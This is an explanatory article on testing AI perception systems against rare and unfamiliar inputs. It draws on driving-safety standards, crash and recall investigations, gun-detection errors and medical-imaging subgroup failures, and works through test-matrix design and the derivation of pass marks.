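# Testing AI perception systems on rare and unfamiliar inputs before release

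## Why good average test scores can hide dangerous misses

A perception system uses sensors and software to identify what is present and where. A car's system might use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect a pedestrian eleven metres ahead, slightly to the left. Hospitals use similar software to find disease in X-rays, and some venues use it to check people for weapons as they enter. Most of these systems rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Developers test the systems on further examples before release, and the scores are often very good. However, a system can earn such a score and still fail on every instance of some rare and dangerous thing. This is partly because of simple arithmetic and partly because of how developers assemble their test data.

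### From camera frame to decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Perception covers the first two. For a single camera frame, it begins when the sensor chip records a brightness for each pixel. Image processing then corrects the colours and compresses the brightness values into the network's input range. If the sun has turned part of the frame solid white, no later stage can recover what was there from that frame. The neural network takes the processed image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name ("person", "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box whose score falls below a set threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes across frames into objects, each with a position and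 a speed. The planner, which decides whether to brake or steer, usually receives only this list of objects and not the image.

The powered wheelchair in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) has two forward-facing cameras that record depth as well as colour. A detector restricted to the class "person" draws a box around each pedestrian. The depth readings inside the box give a position, and consecutive positions give a velocity. The position error was at most about 18 cm, which is small compared with the ellipse that represents each pedestrian, whose semi-axes are at least 50 and 40 cm. But that accuracy applies only to people the detector has found. If it misses someone, the system has no position, velocity or ellipse for that person, and the planner treats the space as free unless another sensor detects something there. A tracker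 can fill a gap of a frame or two, but only if the detector has found the person in other frames.

### What the usual test measures

A detector network learns from training data, which consists of images in which people have marked the objects. Because it could do well on those images by memorising them, developers hold back part of the collection, the held-out test set, and score the finished network on that part. This guards against memorising but does little about gaps in the collection itself. If nobody photographed an overturned lorry, none appears in the training or test data, and the score is the same whether or not the network can recognise one. The method assumes that training, test and real-world inputs all come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

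Held-out test scenes can also be more familiar to a model than they look. NAVSIMv1 is a standard benchmark for driving models that plan a path directly from sensor data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test places hardly overlapped, trained the same models on each split, and compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when the places were new to them. A baseline with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest drop, scored 6.9 points lower where one of the original training drives had passed the same spot, but only 0.7 points lower elsewhere.

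Most of the modest drop in DiffusionDrive's average score came from an increase in complete failures. The share of scenes where it scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues offers some contrary evidence. They removed Pittsburgh from one model's training data and found no drop in its score on a test that partly uses re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues did the same with two other models but tested them on recorded Pittsburgh scenes, and both lost about 11 points. It is still unclear whether the drop also occurs on re-rendered scenes. In any case, an unvisited street in a familiar city is only slightly novel.

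### New content and new conditions

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of such input. A "semantic" corner case contains new content, such as an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary picture. A "co-variate" corner case shows familiar content under new conditions that change how the whole picture looks. In the paper's example, a network is trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no bad weather or aeroplanes. For that network, an aeroplane is a semantic corner case, and an ordinary street in fog is a co-variate one.

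Let P be the distribution of images x and labels y in the training data. Every corner case has P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain practically nothing like it. With new content, the label is missing from the training data, so P(y) ≈ 0, though the image as a whole is ordinary. With new conditions, the label is present but the image is unfamiliar, so P(y) > 0 and P(x) ≈ 0. An image can combine new content with new conditions, and Schmidt and colleagues built a test for this by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, an existing set of road images with unexpected objects.

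On this view, an input is a corner case only relative to a particular body of data. Schmidt and colleagues point out that traffic jams, which one older classification lists as an anomaly, are exactly where the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate (at Level 3 the car drives itself and a person must be ready to take over). Fog would likewise stop being a corner case once the developer adds foggy images to the training set. Hodge and colleagues are more cautious, and they seem right to be. A network may still fail to learn a rare traffic sign that appears in a handful of training images, and settings that maximise the overall score can leave it unable to recognise one particular sign. Having an example in the training data is a reason to expect success, but only a test on that kind of example can confirm it.

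Deliberate attacks, such as a sticker designed to make a network misread a stop sign, are a different subject. Engineers can try to estimate how often glare or fallen cargo occurs, but an attacker searches for the most damaging input, so how often such inputs arise by chance is a poor guide to the danger.

### The operational design domain and the long tail

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. These conditions may concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself, such as its speed. Developers don't promise that the system will work outside its ODD. An input can lie inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car developed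 for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, so the developer's promise covers that sign even though the network may never have learned it.

Any realistic ODD contains many such rarities, which together make up the long tail. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on driving simulations built from dashcam videos of roadworks, sorts them into rare objects (debris, animals), rare layouts (temporary lane closures, washed-out markings), rare behaviours (a car on the wrong side of the road) and rare environmental conditions (snow, glare). They often occur together. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event and a vehicle meets each kind once in 100,000 hours of driving, on average. It then meets some unusual event every 100 hours, but a developer who wants ten examples of one particular kind should expect to record a million hours. Collecting more ordinary driving is therefore a slow remedy, because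 almost all of each additional hour repeats situations already in the data.

### Misses, false alarms and the average

A perception system can miss a hazard that is present (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm). Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real hazards that the system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold generally turns some misses into detections but also causes more false alarms.

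The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the use. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, consider a device that warns blind or distracted pedestrians about obstacles. They put recall first because a false alarm causes a needless vibration, while a miss means the user walks into something. A car that brakes by itself can tolerate fewer false alarms. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use unintended braking after a false alarm as their example of hazardous behaviour, because the car behind may run into the braking car.

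If 100 images in a test set of 100,000 contain a rare hazard, a model that misses all 100 and is right about every other image still has an accuracy of 99.9%.

| Group | Images | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hazard | 99,900 | 99,900 | 100% |
| With the hazard | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All images | 100,000 | 99,900 | 99.9% |

The overall score is a weighted mean. If a share p of the images contains the hazard, then

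overall score = (1 − p) × score on the common images + p × score on the rare ones.

With p = 0.001, finding every hazard instead of none raises the average score by only a tenth of a percentage point. The average can even rank the wrong model higher. A second model that finds 90 of the 100 hazards but raises 200 false alarms on the other images gets 99,790 answers right, or 99.79%, so it ranks below the model that finds nothing. The second row of the table shows this failure if someone has marked those 100 images as a group.

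Real systems show the same pattern in less extreme form. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 87% even though it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts (a sensitivity of 47%), because most of the images showed none. In one subgroup, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, accuracy was slightly higher at 89%, but sensitivity was 10% (±10 percentage points).

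Nobody had labelled that subgroup in advance. When the researchers split the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and X-ray angle, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the images by the network's predictions and by visual features from a second, non-medical model. Across the resulting 15 groups, sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. Even the 98% was not a success, because the network called nearly every image in that group positive. For several groups, the researchers could not fully explain from the available records what the images had in common. Scoring groups separately can therefore miss the worst group if testers check only the obvious ones.

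The worst group is not always the one with the fewest training examples. Zandi and colleagues trained six small detectors on 25 classes of street obstacle, and mean recall was between 87% and 89%. For dustbins it was only 64% to 68%, despite 1,351 marked dustbins in the training data. Fire hydrants had only 205, yet every detector found all 25 hydrants in the test set. That result deserves some suspicion because 25 is a small number and the test hydrants probably resembled the training ones closely, since all the hydrant pictures came from the researchers' own photography for that class. A buyer relying on the usual summary figure, mean average precision, would also have been misled. This score combines finding objects with drawing accurate boxes around them, and the detector that scored best was not the one that missed the fewest obstacles.

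Misses can cluster even within a very common class. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images of pedestrians and found biases against people who had their legs parallel, had straight elbows, or were seen from the side. Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

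In all of these cases, the camera works and the software runs as written, but the result is still wrong. Car makers have long had a standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers what that standard leaves out. It deals with "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. It excludes cybersecurity threats. The first full edition dates from 2022, and a second had reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

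A central concept in the standard is the triggering condition, a specific circumstance that activates a weakness and starts a chain of events towards hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The weakness is the system's inaccurate perception, which is always present. The triggering condition is whatever about that sign, on that road, causes the mistake. Harm requires a further condition, such as a driver following too closely to stop in time. A weakness may therefore go undetected through a long test because its triggering condition never occurred.

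The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" means known to the developer. The 100 images in the worked example belong to area 3 until someone marks them as a group and looks at the score, which moves the hazard to area 2. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, describes validation as a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which become known once they are found. The developer can then retrain the network, add a sensor or restrict the ODD, and if a new test confirms that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1. ISO 21448 prescribes a procedure for these steps, with criteria for when the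 remaining risk is low enough.

The size of each area reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how bad the outcome is, so a developer could eliminate hundreds of minor hazards and leave most of the risk in place. The long tail makes area 3 particularly hard to reduce. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events follow a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident of safety before release may be too expensive for any developer, even if every hazard found so far has a fix.

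## How deployed systems have missed unusual inputs

Accident investigations and recalls can reveal previously unknown hazards. Investigators can often obtain the data that a vehicle recorded, which may show whether the system lost the signal, gave an object the wrong label or reported it too late. But because an investigation starts when something has gone wrong, it does not count the times the same system handled the same kind of input correctly, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without that count. Testers can use the cases below to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how often it will happen or judge which manufacturer's system is safest.

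| Failure | Documented case | What to check in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, fog or dust hides the scene, and the warning comes late or never | Tesla, nine crashes under investigation from 2024 | Whether the warning leaves the driver time to act |
| The system is not built to detect this object or movement | Tesla, Williston, 2016 | Ordinary vehicles seen from the side or on crossing paths |
| The label keeps changing, and the system discards the object's past positions | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | The predicted path over the whole approach |
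| Smoke hides a scene that the vehicle should avoid | Zoox, Las Vegas, 2026 | The response to the smoke and to what lies behind it |
| The camera has no usable view of the object, or a harmless object resembles a dangerous one | Gun detection in Nashville and Baltimore County, 2025 | The cameras as installed, at real distances, with look-alike objects |
| A class contains a subgroup that the model misses | Chest X-rays | A separate score for each subgroup |

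### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and to warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor, which checks during use whether the input is too poor or too unfamiliar to rely on.

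The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024, when it had reports of four crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, the agency called sun glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common". When NHTSA closed this stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to its closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

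In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception therefore failed, and the monitor did not report the failure in time.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and apparently would not have affected the other six. An earlier warning can change a crash without preventing it, and Tesla based its estimate on crashes it already knew about. In April 2025 Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" technique had eliminated the problem with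 glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when the update to the monitor had gone out or which vehicles had it.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Dividing nine by the roughly 2.4 million vehicles under investigation would not give a failure rate, because that requires the number of times FSD was running when glare, fog or dust degraded the view. That number includes the times when FSD warned the driver early enough and nothing happened, which crash reports don't cover.

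NHTSA closed PE24031 and, on the same day, upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis (EA26002), a deeper stage of investigation. It covers about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. In the opening document, NHTSA also raised concerns about the updated monitor, so it is now investigating the remedy as well as the original fault.

### A lorry crossing the road

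On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. The driver had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the vehicle ahead.

After a fatal crash involving a car in Autopilot mode, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the "white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky", according to a statement quoted in Quartz's *A Tesla was involved in a fatal crash while in autopilot mode*. Tesla also called the circumstances of the impact "extremely rare".

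The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla had not designed the car's system to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the system did not identify this one. Its collision warning and automatic braking were designed to detect slow, stopped or slowing vehicles ahead in the same lane. The system could also brake for an object it had failed to classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The recorded data contain no sign that the system detected anything in the car's path. It gave no collision warning and did not brake, although the shape of the road meant that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

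Witness and camera evidence doesn't settle whether the white trailer blended into the pale sky, as Tesla suggested. A witness told investigators that sun glare was not a problem, but a trailer can blend in without glare, and the images recovered from the car's camera came from an unrelated event. Judging by track tests, which are better evidence, the car would probably have missed a dark trailer under a grey sky too. According to the NTSB, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300, and the Tesla avoided a crash in most of the tests in which it came up behind another vehicle. Neither car responded effectively to a vehicle that drove straight across its path or turned left across it. None of the manufacturers that NHTSA asked had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in models up to and including 2016.

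A later crash supports the same conclusion, though only loosely, because the car was a newer model. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a crash in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a semitrailer at an intersection in Delray Beach, Florida, and the driver also died. It happened at 6:17 on a March morning, before sunrise, so the sky was not brightly lit.

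The two explanations lead to different tests. If the problem was contrast, a tester would vary the trailer's colour and the brightness of the sky. If the design left out crossing traffic, the system would fail regardless of colour or brightness, and the tester should first check which movements the specification covers. The choice of tests also depends on the operational design domain. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering was meant for highways with entry and exit ramps, where lorries do not turn across the carriageway. The road at Williston was not such a highway, but the software would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on it. Anyone who took the test conditions from the manual would have left out crossing lorries, even though the software let drivers use the system where they would meet them.

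NHTSA found no defect. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

### A label that kept changing

The Tesla at Williston never detected the lorry. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a street where there was no crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, had lidar, radar and cameras, and none of them had reported a fault. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded:

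| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
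| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. The woman was walking steadily from left to right, and her past positions would have shown this, but after each new label the system predicted that she would stay still or move along the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could predict such a path from observed speed if it kept recognising someone as a pedestrian.

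The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From about 44.5 mph (19.9 m/s), a car within those limits travels about 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds it takes to reach full braking, then another 16 metres before it stops. At its original speed, the car covered that total of 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before impact. When the system first detected the woman, she was still more than 100 metres away, which left ample room to stop.

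The car then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, giving the car time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

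This system could easily have passed a test that scored single frames. It reported an object at nearly every moment, and in some frames the label "bicycle" was arguably correct. The fault appears only when the tester follows one object through the whole approach and compares the predicted path with the real one. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times without exposing the danger. The company had also logged 37 earlier crashes and incidents, at least one of which involved another unusual object. In that case, a test car hit a bent cycle-lane bollard that stuck out into the traffic lane.

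After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version. By Uber's account, that version labelled the woman correctly when she was about 88 metres away and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging, but the engineers knew about this crash when they wrote the new version, which also contained other changes. The replay cannot show how the software would handle a different person with a different object. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which gives the software much more time to classify an object.

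### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke in Las Vegas. The smoke hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working but had not yet placed traffic cones. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with NHTSA, Zoox reported that the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles that ran the software and released an update on 15 July.

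Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The form's field for the cause is blank. The hard braking and the attempt to steer away suggest that the system reacted late to something, but the published account does not show whether that was the smoke, an object inside it or a sudden loss of range.

Those possibilities need separate checks. Smoke, like fog, can weaken the signal from whatever is behind it. But a human driver who sees thick smoke across a road also suspects a fire and keeps away, even if the lane ahead is clear. A system could pass a test of detecting cars through smoke and still drive into a fire scene. A system that relies on cones to recognise a closed road will be weakest in the first minutes of an emergency, before anyone has placed them.

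Zoox said this was the only event of its kind it had experienced. That is more reassuring if its vehicles had often encountered heavy smoke before, but a single event doesn't show how often they had. The regulator already knew about the wider problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

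### Camera position and look-alike objects

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, opened fire in the cafeteria, killed a fellow student and then shot himself. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software, which analyses video from ordinary security cameras and flags suspected guns for a person to check. The software raised no alarm before or during the shooting.

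The school district and Omnilert give different reasons why the software missed the gun. A district spokesman, quoted in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN's Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, that the gun was not visible to the cameras. In a statement printed with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said that the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of those in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room.

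A camera system can miss a gun because it is too far away or because it is out of sight. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, a pistol 20 cm long fills about 38 pixels of that width at 5 metres but fewer than 10 at 20 metres, which leaves the network little to distinguish it from a phone. A better network or a sharper camera may help with distance, but no network can detect a gun while it is outside the camera's view or in a bag until the moment of use. A test on the vendor's own footage would not show how either problem affects this school. Testing for them requires someone to carry a dummy weapon through the building at realistic distances from the cameras, including through places the cameras do not cover.

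Omnilert maintains that its software did not malfunction, noting that the same cafeteria camera later raised alerts when police officers drew their guns. Those alerts show that the connection and the detector worked that day, but they are weak evidence about the missed weapon, because a gun that an officer holds in front of the camera is much easier to detect. Both accounts come from interested parties, since a wounded student is suing Omnilert and the district chose where to install the software. No published inquiry comparable to the NTSB's has determined which account is correct.

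Nine months later, software from the same company, Omnilert, made the opposite error in Maryland. On 20 October 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, it flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm, and armed police handcuffed and searched him (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). Omnilert attributed the error to unusual lighting, the packet's colouring and the way the student held it (quoted in Campus Safety, *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*). Each of these is common enough, but together they produced an image that resembled a gun.

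The district's security department reviewed the false alert and cancelled it, but the headteacher did not know this, and the police became involved. A test of the detector alone would record one false alarm but not what followed. To find out what alarms lead to, testers have to send some through the whole chain of people who act on them, including some that somebody cancels partway.

The Baltimore County system watches more than 7,000 cameras, according to Campus Safety. If each camera raised one false alarm a year, staff would have to deal with about 19 a day. A test set for such a system therefore needs many harmless objects that resemble weapons. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of the technology, told Musa that such systems have mistaken broomsticks for rifles and rulers for knives.

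### Subgroups hidden inside a class

Image labels often cover broad classes, and a network may do well on most of a class while failing on one part of it. In medical imaging this is called hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described it in 2020, and their best-known example concerns collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a network trained to find collapsed lungs scored 0.94 on images with a drain but only 0.77 on images without one. It had apparently learned to rely partly on the drain. The patients without a drain include those who have not yet been treated, and they are the ones who most need the network to work.

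A radiologist could have guessed that subgroup in advance. The worst-performing group in the 2026 study of enlarged hearts by Bissoto and colleagues was harder to predict, and a clustering algorithm found it.

Unlike the crash reports, medical test sets contain the images that the network got right as well as those it got wrong, so testers can calculate a miss rate for each subgroup once someone has marked it. The same approach works on a test track. A lorry seen from the side and a car seen from behind both belong to the class "vehicle", so a single score for all vehicles would have combined them. After Williston, NHTSA tested the rear-end and crossing cases separately, which is why its tests revealed the gap.

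## Deciding what to test and what counts as a pass

Before running the system, a team writes a test plan that sets out where the system will operate, what harm its errors could do and which circumstances could cause those errors. The plan also specifies which combinations of circumstances to test, whether to test cases such as crossing traffic separately, and what result counts as a pass. ISO 21448 gives a procedure for most of these decisions, and under it the developer derives the pass mark for a camera or lidar from the level of risk that is tolerable on the road.

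### Operating conditions, hazards and triggers

Planning starts with the operational design domain (ODD), which the developer should write down as attributes with values, such as "motorways, up to 110 km/h, visibility of at least 150 metres". A tester can check conditions against these values, whereas two people could disagree about whether a drizzly afternoon counts as "good weather". The values may depend on one another, for instance if the permitted speed falls when it rains.

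Tests have to include inputs from outside the ODD, because a system can misjudge where the ODD ends. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In its example, a car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The analysis under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, attached no special safety requirement to this error, because the driver is responsible for switching the feature on in the right place. The analysis under ISO 21448 called for an assessment of the remaining risk, because the error could cause severe injuries that drivers could not always prevent. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the hazard analysis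 in ISO 21448 explicitly extends beyond the ODD.

To list the hazards, the developer takes each kind of perception error and works out what the vehicle would do. For example, the car may not brake if the system misses a pedestrian, and it may brake hard in front of other traffic if the system reports a vehicle that isn't there. ISO 21448 lets the developer drop a behaviour from the list only if every outcome it could lead to is either generally controllable or not really harmful. Unintended braking stays on the list because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is harmful and not generally controllable.

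The next step is to identify the triggering conditions, and no single source will supply them all. Physics can help identify some. For example, raindrops scatter laser light, and a distant object returns fewer lidar points. Incident records contain others that nobody would deduce from physics, such as a person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road, but they cover only what has already gone wrong. Experts can add some of the missing conditions. A firefighter knows that smoke often appears before anyone has put out traffic cones, and a radiologist knows that a chest drain indicates a collapsed lung. Users also notice patterns, such as a car that brakes at the same bridge every morning.

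Each entry should include the circumstance, the error and the resulting behaviour, so that the tester knows what to set up and what to measure. "Glare" is too vague to test, so the entry could instead read "Low sun behind an overhead sign makes the detector report a stationary vehicle, and the car brakes."

### Turning conditions into a test matrix

Conditions also occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a team varies light, weather, object, distance and background, with four levels of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 20 runs per combination, the team needs 20,480 runs.

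Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests. The team picks a set in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so the team needs at least 16 tests. Here 16 are enough, as the grid below shows. Each cell is one test and gives the object, the distance at which it comes into view, and what is behind it.

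| | Dry | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Daylight** | Pedestrian, 15 m, wall | Cyclist, 60 m, sky | Crossing lorry, 120 m, parked cars | Fallen cargo, 30 m, trees |
| **Low sun** | Cyclist, 30 m, parked cars | Pedestrian, 120 m, trees | Fallen cargo, 60 m, wall | Crossing lorry, 15 m, sky |
| **Dusk** | Crossing lorry, 60 m, trees | Fallen cargo, 15 m, parked cars | Pedestrian, 30 m, sky | Cyclist, 120 m, wall |
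| **Night** | Fallen cargo, 120 m, sky | Crossing lorry, 30 m, wall | Cyclist, 15 m, trees | Pedestrian, 60 m, parked cars |

Five factors with four levels each form ten pairs of factors and 160 pairs of levels. Each test covers ten pairs of levels, one for each pair of factors, so 16 tests cover all 160 with no repeats. If a test fails, the cause might be a single factor or any of the ten pairs, so the team has to rerun the test, changing one factor at a time.

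The 16 tests in the grid cover only a quarter of the possible combinations of three factor levels, 160 out of 640. For example, the crossing lorry appears in low sun only once, at 15 metres in snow, so a detector that missed the lorry only in low sun at 60 metres would pass every test.

Covering all 640 three-way combinations takes at least 64 tests, since any three factors have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and a suitable array of 64 exists. Running 64 tests instead of 16 adds little work in a simulator but a lot on a track, where testers have to wait for fog. The extra tests are worth running when a miss could kill someone, or when there is a physical reason to expect three factors to act together. For example, when the sun is low and the road is wet, the road reflects light into the camera, and a distant object fills so few pixels that a small loss of contrast can hide it. A team worried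 only about this mechanism could keep the 16 tests and add 15 more, so that low sun and rain together are tested with every object at every distance.

Even full coverage of the grid would leave some conditions untested. The detector might fail at 80 metres but pass at 60 and 120, or fail because of something outside the five factors, such as a dirty lens. Patel and colleagues describe a method that combines this kind of testing with sampling of the values, and report that it still depends on expert judgement and on how the tester divides a continuous quantity into levels. If some pairs of levels are impossible within the ODD, the team also needs a different array.

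The share of tests passed does not estimate risk on the road, because the test grid gives a snowy night as much weight as dry daylight, whatever the local climate. Each run should cover the whole approach to the object, as the Tempe crash showed.

### From tolerable risk to a pass mark for the detector

A team with a list of tests still needs to know how many failures it can accept. ISO 21448 starts from the acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that is tolerable for the whole vehicle. The developer then derives a validation target from this criterion, which is a measurable result that would justify concluding that the vehicle meets it. The developer can use the same reasoning to set a performance target for one component, such as the detector.

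Under the standard, a developer may justify an acceptance criterion by arguing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as comparable systems already in use, or that any further reduction in risk would be impracticable. In the standard's worked example, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

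The table carries that hazard down to a single triggering condition. The formulas follow the standard's example, but all the traffic figures are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 500 billion km driven a year, 250,000 rear-end collisions | One collision per 2 million km |
| Acceptance criterion | Safety factor of 2 | At most one collision per 4 million km |
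| Tolerable rate of unintended braking | 1 in 20 such events causes a collision | At most one event per 200,000 km |
| Validation target | 95% confidence | No event in about 600,000 km |
| Performance target for the detector | 1 in 100 false vehicles makes the car brake | At most one false vehicle per 2,000 km |
| Share for road signs | Half the allowance, one relevant sign every 10 km | At most one false vehicle per 400 signs |

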